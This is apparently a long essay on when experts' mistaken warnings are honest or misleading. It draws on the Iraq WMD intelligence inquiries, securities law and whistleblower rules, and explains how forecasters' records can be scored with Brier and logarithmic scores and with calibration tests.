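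A warning without a number can be a very weak claim. "This dam could fail" is true of almost any dam, so an engineer can nearly always say it without lying. But suppose she says it gravely to an owner whose dam has a one-in-a-million chance of failing. He will assume she thinks the danger is worth worrying about, though she knows it isn't.

Philosophers usually call it misleading, rather than lying, to say something true in order to suggest something false. Marsili gives the example of a student who truthfully tells the dean that his professor was sober at yesterday's lecture, wanting the dean to think that the professor usually isn't. Some linguists would count this as a lie, and experiments suggest that ordinary people rely less on literal meaning to judge whether someone lied than philosophers had assumed.

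### Carelessness, indifference and too much certainty

A careless expert believes her warning, so she is honest in Augustine's sense, but that is a low standard. *When liars are considered honest*, by Lewandowsky, Garcia and colleagues, distinguishes "belief-speaking", saying sincerely what one thinks, from "fact-speaking", trying to say how things are. The paper uses this distinction to explain how 75% of Republicans could consider Donald Trump honest in 2018, when fact-checkers had recorded a great many false statements by Trump. It notes that he may have sincerely believed his false claim that vaccines cause autism.

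Lewandowsky and colleagues also analysed four million tweets by members of Congress. Among Republicans, tweets that sounded more like belief-speaking tended to link to less trustworthy news sites. They found no such pattern among Democrats. The analysis can't show whether the politicians believed what they wrote, because it relied on how close a tweet's language was to words such as "feel" and "suppose", or "evidence" and "evaluate".

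Some experts give warnings without caring whether they are true. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called talk of this kind "bullshit" in a 1986 essay. For example, a consultant who enjoys attention might announce on television that a dam has a serious leak without knowing what the inspection report says.

Philosophers disagree about whether the consultant is lying. Seana Shiffrin, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks that people lie if they assert something without qualification when they have no view about whether it is true. By Marsili's test the consultant is not lying, because she doesn't think her statement is more likely to be false than true. Either way, she is insincere, because she expresses confidence she does not have. The careless engineer would be dismayed to learn of her mistake and the consultant would not mind, but an outsider may find it hard to tell them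 apart.

An expert can be too certain in what she thinks or in what she says. An engineer may be 90% sure that a dam will fail when the evidence supports only 10%. If she tells the owner "90%", she is sincere but unjustified, like Augustine's man who thinks he knows what he doesn't. Another engineer may be 60% sure and say "this dam will fail". By Marsili's test she isn't lying, but she is claiming more confidence than she has. If she were only 10% sure, the same words would be a lie. Whether Mathews lied about the epidemic therefore depends on how likely he thought it was, which we can't determine from his letter alone.

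### Leaving out doubts

An expert can mislead people without overstating anything. Suppose five instruments indicate that soil is moving under a dam and a sixth indicates that it isn't. The engineer tells the owner only about the five, which by themselves justify a risk estimate of 5%. The repair is worth its cost if the risk is above 2%. If the sixth reading would lower the estimate to 4%, the owner should make the repair either way. If it would lower the estimate to 1%, he shouldn't, and the engineer has hidden the fact that matters most to his decision.

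By the traditional definition she has not lied in either case, because everything she said was true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example. John asks his girlfriend Mary if she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks. That is true, but she had a date with him the night before.

An expert cannot list every doubt she has, and an owner would not want her to, but she needs to mention the ones that could change his mind.

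### Exaggerating for a good cause

The engineer who privately puts the risk at 1% but tells the owner 5%, to be on the safe side, is lying by the traditional definition, because she believes the figure is false and wants him to believe it. She is still lying if she does it out of concern for the town, though that motive may make us think better of her. The owner would also find the lie hard to detect, because an estimate like this depends on judgement and he can't look up the right answer.

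Critics have often accused the climate scientist Stephen Schneider of recommending this kind of exaggeration. They cite remarks he made to the magazine *Discover* in 1989, which he reprinted in Schneider (1996). As scientists, he said, he and his colleagues had to tell the whole truth, including "all the doubts, the caveats, the ifs, ands, and buts". As human beings, they also wanted to reduce the risk of disastrous climate change, which required public support and therefore a lot of media coverage. So they had to "offer up scary scenarios", simplify and dramatise, and "make little mention of any doubts we might have". He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve. Each scientist had to decide on the right balance between being effective and being honest, and he hoped that meant "being both".

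In March 1996 the economist Julian Simon wrote in the American Physical Society's newspaper that Schneider had said scientists "should consider stretching the truth". Schneider had not said this, and APS News (1996) printed a correction and gave him space to reply. He complained that people who quoted the interview almost always left out its last sentence and the phrase "double ethical bind". He wrote that he had been criticising a style of journalism that leaves no time for caveats, and that he rejected the idea that the end justifies the means.

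This explanation fits what Schneider had written before the interview. In his 1988 editorial *The Greenhouse Effect and the U.S. Summer of 1988*, he complained that most reports on that year's heat and drought had linked them to global warming with little discussion of the uncertainty. He feared that scientists would lose credibility if the next summer was cold and wet. He preferred to compare a region's summer weather to a roll of dice with, say, 120 faces. Greenhouse gases replace some of the cold faces with warm ones, so hot summers become more likely, but a single hot summer can't show that the dice are loaded. A scientist can make this comparison in a twenty-second television interview and convey both the danger and the uncertainty.

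Schneider's critics still have a point about the interview. A scientist who makes "little mention" of important doubts misleads people, even if she says nothing false. The editorial also describes seeking a balance between being effective and being honest, as if a scientist might reasonably give up a little honesty to be more effective.

His practical advice was better than that phrase. He wanted scientists to explain that "what can happen" and "what are the odds" are scientific questions, while how to respond is a choice about values. He also advised them to publish longer articles and books, so that anyone who wanted the caveats could find them. Most television viewers will never read these, so a scientist with only twenty seconds still needs to mention any doubt that could change their minds.

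## What evidence shows that a mistaken expert was honest?

Only Mathews, the American health secretary in 1976, knew how likely he thought a swine flu epidemic was. Other people have to infer an expert's belief from what she says and does, and some of these signs are much stronger evidence than others. The likelihood ratio measures that strength. Here it is the probability of seeing a sign if the expert did not believe her warning, divided by the probability of seeing it if she did.

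### Signs of belief

Suppose 10% of engineers who warn about dams do not believe their own warnings. An engineer warns a dam's owner and then writes to a colleague, "Between us, the dam is fine." Perhaps 20% of insincere engineers would write such a note, and 1% of sincere engineers would write one as a joke or in a moment of doubt. The note raises the probability that she was insincere from 10% to 69%. If investigators had instead searched her letters and found no such note, the probability would have fallen only to about 8%, because most insincere engineers would not have written one either.

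An expert's private statements help show what she believed, because she usually has less to gain from misleading the people who hear them. They are weaker evidence if she expected them to leak, or if she made them after the event, as the swine flu advisers did.

A personal sacrifice is harder to fake than a statement. If an engineer who warns that a dam may fail lives below it and sells her house at a loss, she probably means what she says. Some followers of the woman who predicted a great flood for December 1954 gave up jobs and possessions beforehand. They plainly believed her, although they had no good reason to. Failing to act on a warning is much weaker evidence of insincerity than sacrifice is of sincerity. Many seismologists live in Californian cities where they expect a serious earthquake, because a small yearly risk can justify stronger buildings without justifying a move. A sacrifice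 is also weaker evidence if the expert gains from it, as when someone resigns in protest and a publisher is waiting for their book.

If an expert makes ten unrelated errors, each equally likely to exaggerate or understate the danger, the chance that all ten exaggerate it is 1 in 1,024. Bad luck is therefore a poor explanation for such a pattern, but a strong belief can produce it without any dishonesty. An engineer who is sure a dam is failing will recheck the readings that surprise her and accept the ones she expected. Her errors are then no longer independent, and all of them may exaggerate the danger.

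Disclosing doubts is evidence that an expert was honest. An engineer who has five alarming readings and one reassuring one weakens her own case by mentioning the reassuring one, which someone who had invented the danger would seldom do. Leaving it out is weaker evidence of dishonesty, since she may have been short of space or an editor may have cut it. The omission is stronger evidence if she discussed the reading with colleagues but kept it from the owner she was warning.

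An expert's response to contrary evidence also helps show whether she was honest, though less than people assume. Correcting a mistake promptly suggests that she cares about the truth, because it hurts her reputation somewhat. Refusing to correct it is ambiguous, because sincere people also cling to their beliefs. Changing her reasons for the same advice is more suspicious. If her evidence of a leak proves wrong and she still recommends the same repair for quite different reasons, the leak may never have been her main reason.

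### Why a motive proves little

An engineer who hopes to win the repair contract has a motive to exaggerate. But if the firms that inspect dams also repair them, many honest engineers have that motive too. If all dishonest engineers and 80% of honest ones have it, learning that this engineer does raises the probability that she is dishonest from 10% to about 12%.

People also have motives to reassure. An engineer may lose a client by finding an expensive fault, and an official who evacuates a town unnecessarily can expect ridicule. Clifford's shipowner saved the cost of a refit by deciding that his ship was sound. People who reject a warning because of the warner's interests should also examine the interests of those who say there is no danger. Critics who say that AI companies exaggerate the danger of their products to advertise them need evidence beyond that motive to show that the companies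 don't believe their own warnings.

A motive is stronger evidence of dishonesty when the expert's conduct fits it. An engineer who finds faults only in dams that her own firm could repair owes an explanation. Even then she may be sincere, because money can bias her judgement without her noticing. A conflict of interest is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that her warning was justified than to doubt that she meant it, and the dam's owner would do best to get a second opinion from an engineer who can't bid for the work.

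### The American guidance on honest error

Universities that investigate scientists for fraud regularly have to judge whether a mistake was honest. The US Office of Research Integrity oversees such cases in research that the Public Health Service funds. Its rules define misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and exclude honest error and differences of opinion. The office proposed a definition of honest error but dropped it after commenters objected that the definition did not make the rules clearer, according to HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024).

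Under the Office of Research Integrity's non-binding *Guidance on Honest Error* (2025), a university doesn't have to disprove honest error if nobody has produced evidence of it. It must consider any such evidence, whoever supplies it. If it decides that the error was honest, it may close the case, even at the preliminary stage. A similar split of responsibilities is sensible for warnings. A critic who alleges that an expert lied needs more evidence than the fact that the warning was wrong, and an expert who claims to have made an honest mistake should be able to say what it was.

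The office recommends starting with the scientist's records, including raw data, notebooks and drafts, to see whether she followed the accepted practices of her field. This test is easy to apply to engineers too, because they leave similar records. However, poor records are better evidence of carelessness than of lying.

Investigators should also check whether the expert's evidence supports her account. For example, an engineer who blames a misplaced decimal point should be able to show them the page where it appears.

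The next recommendation is to search the expert's other papers and grant applications for a pattern. Three falsified graphs in three papers suggest fraud. A long run of false alarms about dams doesn't suggest dishonesty if the engineer gave each dam only a small chance of failing, but it would be a sign of dishonesty if she repeatedly left reassuring readings out of her reports.

The office also wants investigators to ask whether an honest error is scientifically plausible, for example by checking whether someone altered the results. For a warning, a reviewer can ask whether other competent engineers might have made the same mistake with the same readings. If there are many allegations, the office suggests checking whether most of the errors made the data fit the hypothesis. This check works less well for warnings, because engineers often make deliberately cautious assumptions, which is honest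 if they say so.

Finally, investigators should consider how the scientist behaves. The Office of Research Integrity gives the example of someone who readily admits a mistake but doesn't try to explain it. It doesn't say how to weigh this, but a quick admission may be a way of ending the questions. Another example is a scientist who understands the subject poorly. That makes an innocent mistake more believable, though an engineer who uses this defence has to admit that her expertise was limited. The last example, taking reasonable steps to correct the work, applies best to other experts. An engineer who finds her own mistake and telephones the owner the same day has acted as one would expect an honest person to act.

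These tests work well when investigators can compare a published result with an original, or an engineer's report with her instrument readings. If she judged that the risk was 10%, they have no original to check that judgement against, so they depend on her notes and on what she told other people at the time.

### What the analysts believed about Iraq

The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003. Their main public argument was that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to develop nuclear ones. Investigators later found that Iraq's weapons programmes no longer existed. Lord Butler, a retired head of the British civil service, reported on the intelligence in 2004, and an American commission did so in 2005. Sir John Chilcot's much broader inquiry reported in 2016.

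In October 2002 American intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of assessment. They wrote that Iraq had 100 to 500 tons of chemical weapons and mobile factories for making biological weapons, and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) called the agencies "dead wrong in almost all" of their judgements, but concluded that the analysts had told the president what they believed.

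The commissioners' staff questioned the analysts closely, and all of them denied changing a judgement under political pressure. Their denials are only modest evidence, since analysts who had given in would have had good reason to deny it, and nobody testified under oath. The history of the mistakes is more persuasive. Throughout the 1990s the agencies had assumed that Iraq was hiding weapons, and they made most of their basic errors well before the October estimate. Long after the estimate's findings had begun to prove wrong, one of its main drafters told the commissioners that he would still give it an "A". He would be more likely to say that if he still believed he had done a good job than if he had known the estimate was false.

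The errors about Iraq's weapons did run in one direction. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, a US Senate committee found that officials had treated ambiguous evidence as conclusive and minimised evidence against the weapons. But the same agencies had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War and were determined not to do so again. Butler saw something similar in Britain, describing assessments "coloured by over-reaction to previous errors" in a passage quoted in the UK government's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2005). He said he had found no deliberate distortion or culpable negligence, in the statement reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *'Collective' Misjudgements, the Butler Report finds 'Serious Flaws'* (2004).

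The CIA responded badly when the evidence changed. Much of the case for mobile biological factories came from an Iraqi informant code-named Curveball. After the invasion, a CIA analyst went to Iraq and discovered that Curveball had been abroad during an accident he claimed to have witnessed. The analyst's director accused him of "making waves", and the analyst had to leave the CIA's weapons centre. The agency withdrew Curveball's reports in May 2004, but by March 2005 the centre had still not published a new assessment of Iraq's biological weapons. Managers had worried about how a retreat would look and that Curveball might prove right. They weren't candid after the war, but this isn't good evidence that they had disbelieved Curveball before it.

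Before the war, officers in the CIA's espionage branch spent months pointing out problems with Curveball. Witnesses disagreed about whether the agency's leaders had heard of these problems. The WMD Commission said it was not equipped to assign blame to individuals. Its finding of sincerity is therefore convincing for the analysts as a group, but it doesn't settle what every official knew.

### What they had reason to believe

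The analysts had reasonable grounds for suspicion. Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and against its own people. It had also concealed programmes that it declared only after Saddam's son-in-law defected in 1995. UN inspectors could not account for all the old stocks, and Saddam kept obstructing their work until they left in 1998. The commissioners thought that an estimate openly based on this history would still have been wrong, but "far more defensible".

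The agencies supported their suspicions with secret information that was nearly worthless. Besides Curveball, they relied on a source from an Iraqi exile group months after military intelligence had declared him a fabricator. They also disagreed about why they believed Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. The CIA thought Iraq was buying aluminium tubes for centrifuges, which enrich uranium, and would not have reached its conclusion without the tubes. The Department of Energy, which had more expertise in nuclear technology, did not think the tubes were for centrifuges but considered Iraq's other purchases and activities enough evidence. Each rejected the other's argument, but the estimate counted both among the "most agencies" that believed the programme had restarted.

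The Carnegie Endowment (2004), an American think tank, judged that the agencies' public assessments had been fairly reasonable until 2002. Early that year the agencies had no direct evidence that any chemical or biological weapons remained, but thought that some might. The commissioners, who could read the secret reports, concluded that most of the errors had begun earlier.

Inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and found very little. Suppose an analyst gave Iraq a 90% chance of having weapons and thought that, if so, the inspectors had a 50% chance of finding them by March. When they found none, she should have lowered her estimate to about 82%. If she had given the inspectors an 80% chance, she should have lowered it to about 64%. In either case, she could honestly have kept believing that Iraq had weapons, but with less confidence.

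Chilcot's Iraq Inquiry (2016) found that neither British policymakers nor the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers, examined the possibility that Iraq had no weapons. They attributed the lack of evidence to Iraq's skill at hiding things and treated its denials as further deceit. Chilcot and his colleagues thought that the chief inspector's report of 7 March 2003, which described better cooperation, should certainly have prompted a review. So even without hindsight, the suspicion that Iraq had weapons was justified in 2002, but the detailed and confident claims were not. Those claims became harder to defend in the last weeks before the war.

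### What governments said

On 24 September 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons, with a foreword by the prime minister, Tony Blair. The Iraq Inquiry compared the foreword with the judgements of the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC). In *What the Butler said*, Pullinger contrasts Blair's speech to Parliament that day with what the JIC had written a month earlier.

| | What the JIC had judged | What Blair wrote or said |
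|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Iraq had continued to produce chemical and biological agents, the toxic substances and germs that go into such weapons | The intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Iraq had continued to produce weapons |
| Nuclear weapons | Iraq had sought useful materials and recalled specialists, but could not build a weapon while sanctions remained effective | The intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still trying to develop them |
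| Quality of the intelligence | The JIC knew "little" about Iraq's chemical and biological work since late 1998 | The intelligence was "extensive, detailed and authoritative" |

New intelligence from an untried source in September had made the dossier's drafters more confident. The Secret Intelligence Service withdrew that intelligence in July 2003. Weapons experts in the defence ministry had questioned how certain the dossier sounded, but their superiors overruled them based on a report the experts were not allowed to see. Butler concluded that the experts' concerns were justified.

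The dossier also claimed that Iraq could use chemical and biological weapons within 45 minutes. It did not explain that the claim referred only to battlefield weapons, and Butler thought the JIC should not have included it in that form.

Doubts often disappeared as officials passed information on. The Conversation's *Chilcot scolds Britain's intelligence community for its role in the Iraq War* reports that Foreign Office advice to Blair in December 2001 left out the JIC's caveats. In Washington, officials removed phrases such as "we assess" from the summary of the October estimate when they edited it to match a paper for the public. Nobody told Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, about the doubts over Curveball. He worked hard to remove every doubtful item from his speech to the UN in February 2003, which is good evidence that he meant what he said.

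In the Iraq Inquiry's public statement, Chilcot said the government had presented the threat "with a certainty that was not justified". The inquiry did not question that Blair believed Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. But it found that he had deliberately written about what he believed the intelligence established, and that this went beyond what the Joint Intelligence Committee had judged.

### The case that leaders deceived the public

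Many people think the inquiries were too kind. Reg Keys, whose son died in Iraq, told reporters that "everybody was lied to", according to Fortune (2016). Scott Ritter, a former UN weapons inspector, denied in Salon (2004) that there had been any intelligence failure. In the same article, Ray McGovern, a retired American intelligence officer, called the British inquiries "clubbish". He had a point about their independence, since Chilcot had served on Butler's committee. The American commission had no authority to investigate how politicians used the intelligence.

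Salon's *The devil's in the detail* (2004) argues that the body of Butler's report shows a wider gap between Blair's claims and the intelligence than its verdict does. The Independent's *Chilcot report* interprets Chilcot's findings as showing "a deliberate policy of exaggeration and omission". The inquiry's own summary contains nothing that strong, and it accepts that Blair's office did not improperly influence the dossier's text.

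Private messages partly support the critics. In September 2002 Jonathan Powell, Blair's chief of staff, wrote to colleagues that they had to make clear they were not claiming evidence of "an imminent threat". Blair later called the threat "serious and current", which many people would have taken to mean much the same thing. But Powell was asking for more candour, and he expressed no doubt that the weapons existed. Blair also told Parliament that he could not say Saddam would use the weapons that year or the next.

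Blair told his critics in 2004, "No one lied, no one made up the intelligence" (The Washington Times, 2004). He was probably sincere in believing that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. He expected an invasion that would expose him if there were none, and his government remained confident that searchers would find them, although ministers began to lower public expectations almost as soon as the war started. When no stockpiles turned up, he emphasised Saddam's intention to rebuild the programmes. The Iraq Inquiry noted that this was not the explanation he had given before the war.

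Blair's denial doesn't address the charge that he misrepresented the strength of the evidence. He could have sincerely believed that Iraq had the weapons while knowing that the intelligence did not establish this "beyond doubt", and the JIC had repeatedly warned ministers that its information was limited. But Blair's office consulted the JIC's chairman about the foreword, and the committee did not correct it. The evidence shows that Blair misled the public about how much the agencies knew, but it doesn't show whether he realised he was doing so.

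### How the law draws the line

Courts also have to decide when a sincere opinion misleads. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the US Supreme Court heard a case against a pharmacy company that had told investors it believed its contracts were lawful. The federal government later accused the company of taking illegal payments from drug manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought its shares sued.

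Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the court that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it proves wrong. An opinion can still contain a false statement if the speaker doesn't believe it or supports it with a false fact. It can also mislead by omission. An investor who reads that a company believes its conduct is lawful will assume the company has made some reasonable inquiry. If the company never consulted a lawyer, or its lawyers had advised that the conduct was unlawful, the statement may be misleading even though the directors believed it.

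Kagan did not require companies to disclose every doubt. If six senior lawyers approve a contract and one junior colleague hesitates, the company does not have to disclose that hesitation. Investors know that opinions often involve weighing conflicting facts, and they should read any hedges and disclaimers alongside the opinion.

The decision concerns the documents that American companies file when they sell shares, but its reasoning also fits engineers' warnings and a prime minister's foreword, which it does not govern. An owner who hears "I believe this dam will fail" assumes that the engineer has inspected it. Readers of Blair's foreword would have assumed that the intelligence behind "beyond doubt" was strong, and the missing warnings about its limits were directly relevant to that assumption.

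The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law that they learn of through their work. Suppose an engineer at a nuclear power station reports that her employer is breaking safety rules, and an inspection finds that it is not. The directive forbids her employer to punish her if she had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true when she reported it and she used a channel that the directive allows. According to the preamble, she keeps this protection if she made an honest mistake, and her motives, such as dislike of her manager, are irrelevant.

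The directive does not protect someone who honestly believed the rumour she reported but had no reasonable grounds to believe it. The penalties it requires governments to impose apply only to people who knowingly report false information, so she would not face them for her carelessness.

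## How can an expert's record of warnings be scored?

An engineer can believe every warning she gives about dams, have reasonable grounds for each, and still be a poor judge of dams. No one could tell this from her record on one dam, but they might after several hundred, if she wrote down her predictions in a form that later events could confirm or contradict.

### What to write down

Each entry in an expert's record needs an event, a probability, a deadline and a condition. "This dam is in serious danger unless you act" leaves all four vague. People could score the warning "If the owner makes no repairs, there is a 10% chance that this dam will release water uncontrollably before 1 January 2032." The engineer should also record a probability for each dam she passes as safe, because a list of warnings alone can't show which failures she missed.

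If the owner repairs a dam, the expert's warning about it drops out of her score. Owners tend to repair the dams that look worst, so the dams left in the record are mostly the less alarming ones, and she may look more alarmist than she was. She can partly correct for this by recording claims that can be checked even if the dam is repaired, such as an 80% chance that the workmen will find cavities under its left end.

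### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951 American intelligence agencies told the government that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials who had approved the wording, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The other man was startled, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds.

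Kent then asked his colleagues on the board that had approved the estimate what odds they had meant. Their figures ran from about 20% to 80%, so they had agreed on the wording but not on the risk. No attack came in 1951, so the forecast was sensible if the wording meant 20% and bad if it meant 80%.

Kent and a colleague drew up a table that assigned probabilities to a few phrases. "Almost certain" meant about 93%, "probable" about 75%, "probably not" about 30% and "almost certainly not" about 7%, each with a margin on either side. Some other colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", thought this gave language a bogus precision. Kent admitted that many readers were poets too and would miss the intended meaning however carefully he wrote.

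Kent kept the word "possible", without a modifier, for important dangers whose odds nobody could estimate. Such a warning is honest and may prompt somebody to make contingency plans, but nobody can score it. Kent also saw that readers would stop noticing the word if analysts used it for trivial dangers.

### Calibration and discrimination

An engineer is well calibrated if her probabilities match how often dams fail, so that about one in ten of the dams she gives a 10% chance of failing do fail, and about one in five of those she gives a 20% chance. She discriminates well if she gives higher probabilities to the dams that fail than to the dams that stand. An expert can be good at either of these without being good at the other.

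For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) asked 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO members and partner countries how likely various statements were to be true. Statements they called 90% likely were true 57% of the time, and those they called 10% likely were true 32% of the time. The officials could tell likelier statements from less likely ones, but they were far too confident, especially when they thought a statement was true. Those who answered with words such as "likely" showed the same bias, so Kent's table would have revealed their overconfidence but not corrected it.

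These were quick answers to a survey, mostly about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Carefully considered forecasts may be better. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were less confident than they should have been.

### Two scores

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the harm occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Friedman's officials averaged 0.280, and 68% of them would have done better by answering 50% to everything. It helped to spend about two minutes beforehand reading how overconfident earlier groups had been. Officials who did this averaged 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who didn't.

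The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so lower is again better. Statisticians call both scores "proper", meaning that a forecaster can expect her best score by stating the probability she believes. An engineer who believes a risk is 1% but says 5% to be on the safe side can expect a worse score than if she had said 1%.

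Suppose that many dams each have a true risk of 5%. A careful engineer says 5% every time and a complacent one says 0%.

| Score and forecast | If the dam fails | If the dam stands | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, "5%" | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 |
| Brier, "0%" | 1 | 0 | 0.0500 |
| Logarithmic, "5%" | 3.00 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Logarithmic, "0%" | No limit | 0 | No limit |

The first average is 0.05 × 0.9025 + 0.95 × 0.0025 = 0.0475. The two engineers' Brier scores are almost the same, although a repair is worth its cost when the risk is above 2% and the complacent engineer would persuade every owner not to make one.

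Telling the two forecasters apart would take hundreds of dams. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes a standard test, which divides the average difference between two forecasters' scores by the standard deviation of that difference and multiplies the result by the square root of the number of forecasts. If the forecasters were equally good, a result above 1.96 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. Here the average difference is 0.0025 and its standard deviation is about 0.022, so the result reaches 1.96 at roughly 290 dams. With that many dams, the test would still miss the careful engineer's advantage about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it requires about 600 dams with independent chances of failure, which would take sixty years for an engineer who assesses ten a year.

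The logarithmic score settles the matter at the first failure, because the complacent engineer gave it no chance at all. There is an even chance of a failure among the first 14 dams, and a 95% chance among the first 59. But that speed depends on her saying exactly 0%. If she says 1% instead, the logarithmic score also needs about 600 dams for an 80% chance of telling the two apart, and the Brier score needs more than 900. (The gap between two experts' total logarithmic scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between them, so this is the slow learning of the owner who couldn't choose between engineers A and B.)

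The logarithmic score's severity also makes it sensitive to recording errors. If a clerk records one sound dam as a failure, a forecaster who rightly gave it a 0% chance of failing receives an infinite penalty. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, show that such errors can mean forecasters score better by avoiding extreme probabilities, even when those probabilities are correct.

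Paleka and colleagues also warn against averaging Brier scores over very different questions. They imagine 50 questions about rare events, each with a 5% chance, and 50 questions with even odds. A forecaster who foresees every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the 50-50 questions averages 0.125. Another, who knows only the base rate of the rare events but does somewhat better than chance on the 50-50 questions, gets a better (lower) average of about 0.10. To find out who can foresee disasters, evaluators should therefore score questions about disasters separately, and compare experts only on the same questions.

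### Counting only the disasters

After a catastrophe, journalists look for someone who predicted it. Lerch and colleagues collected headlines about such people from the years after the 2008 financial crisis, when economists who had predicted it gained a reputation for superior foresight. But someone who always predicts disaster would have predicted that crisis too.

They showed the effect with 10,000 simulated observations and three forecasters. One knew as much about each value as anyone could, one always gave the long-run average, and an "extremist" added a large constant to the best forecast.

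| Forecaster | Average squared error, all cases | Average squared error, highest 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Long-run average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist forecaster scores by far the worst over all cases, but the best when only the extreme cases are counted. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma, because forecasters do best by exaggerating if the public judges them only on catastrophes. The effect is strongest when events are hard to predict, as most disasters are.

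The remedy is to select cases by what the forecaster said, not by what happened. An owner can take all the dams an engineer rated at 10% or more and count how many failed. If he cares most about large floods, he can use a score that gives extra weight to the severe end of the scale but still covers every case. In the same simulation, scores of this kind ranked the extremist last again. Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious way to do the same for single-number forecasts, such as tomorrow's highest temperature, but *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) later offered one.

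Critics who collect false alarms do the opposite and select only disasters that never came. On such a list, someone who always says "nothing will happen" has a perfect record. We can use the 88 alleged false alarms that Hansen and Tickner examined to check whether those warnings were false, but not to judge whether the people who gave them were worse forecasters than their critics.

### Calibration without knowledge

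Even a complete record can mislead if people check only its calibration. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, imagine a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain before each wet day and 0% before each dry one, while another gives 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first helps people decide when to carry an umbrella. As Höltgen (2026) writes in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, calibration tells you "how many events will occur, without telling you which ones".

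The ignorant forecaster in that example needs to know how often it rains. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that he can do without even that. If he chooses his forecasts partly at random, he can bring his stated probabilities as close as he likes to the actual frequencies in the long run, even if the weather is chosen to make him fail. A fixed rule can't guarantee this, because it might rain whenever he says less than 50% and stay dry whenever he says more.

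In a simple version of the trick, the forecaster uses only his own record and doesn't study the weather. He looks for two neighbouring numbers, say 40% and 50%, where it has rained more than 40% of the time after he said 40% and less than 50% of the time after he said 50%. He then picks one of the two at random. Rain would worsen his record at 40% and improve it at 50%, and a dry day would do the reverse. Since the weather can't depend on which number he will pick, his errors tend to cancel.

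*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) shows that an informed expert can exploit the same weakness, passing a calibration test while revealing less than she knows. Suppose an engineer knows that fifty dams have a 1% risk of failure and fifty have a 9% risk, but rates all hundred at 5%. About five will fail, as she predicted. If owners buy repairs whenever the risk is above 2%, she will also have persuaded the owners of the fifty safer dams to buy repairs they didn't need.

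Testing calibration alone can penalise the better forecaster. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 cardinals electing a pope from among themselves. One forecaster gives every cardinal a 1% chance and is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five favourites and 0.5% to each of the rest. One of the five wins, which is 20% of them rather than the 10% he forecast, so his calibration is worse. He still has the better Brier score, at about 0.0085 against 0.0099.

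Foster and Hart split the Brier score into a calibration error and a refinement score, which is low when the forecaster has sorted the cases well. If a forecaster gives a 75% chance of rain before every wet day and 25% before every dry one, his calibration error is 0.0625 and his refinement score is a perfect 0. Anyone who keeps his record can soon read his "75%" as "certain". In general, replacing each of a forecaster's numbers with how often the event has followed that number so far removes the calibration error in the long run. An expert who exaggerates consistently is therefore still useful to people who have her record, but nobody can correct a forecaster who says 50% every day.

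When several experts rate the same cases, their records can also be compared. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) describes a test that groups cases by what all the experts said. For example, a dam owner might look only at the dams that one engineer gave a 5% chance of failure and another gave 1%. If about one in twenty of these fail, the first engineer knew something the second did not. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) explores offering forecasters a contract whose payment depends on the outcome and seeing who accepts.

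### Tetlock's political experts

Political experts seldom have any record of this kind, so the psychologist Philip Tetlock made one. Over nearly twenty years he collected forecasts from 284 people who analysed politics or economics for a living, and published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Collins writes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that each question offered three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. The experts divided ten points among the three outcomes, and Tetlock scored them for calibration and discrimination.

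The experts did barely better than someone who gave all three outcomes equal probability, and Berkeley undergraduates did much worse than such a person. Simple rules that projected the recent past into the future beat the experts, and statistical models beat them by a wide margin. Experts did little better with more years of experience or on questions in their own field. The economist Bryan Caplan objected that Tetlock had asked only hard questions, and that the experts would have looked better on a set that included easy ones. That is a fair objection to the comparison with chance, but it doesn't explain why simple rules did better on the same questions.

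How the experts thought did matter. Borrowing from Isaiah Berlin, Tetlock called those who applied one big idea to everything "hedgehogs" and those who drew on many small ones "foxes". The foxes scored higher on both measures. After an unexpected result, foxes changed their minds by about 59% of the amount they should have, and hedgehogs by only 19%.

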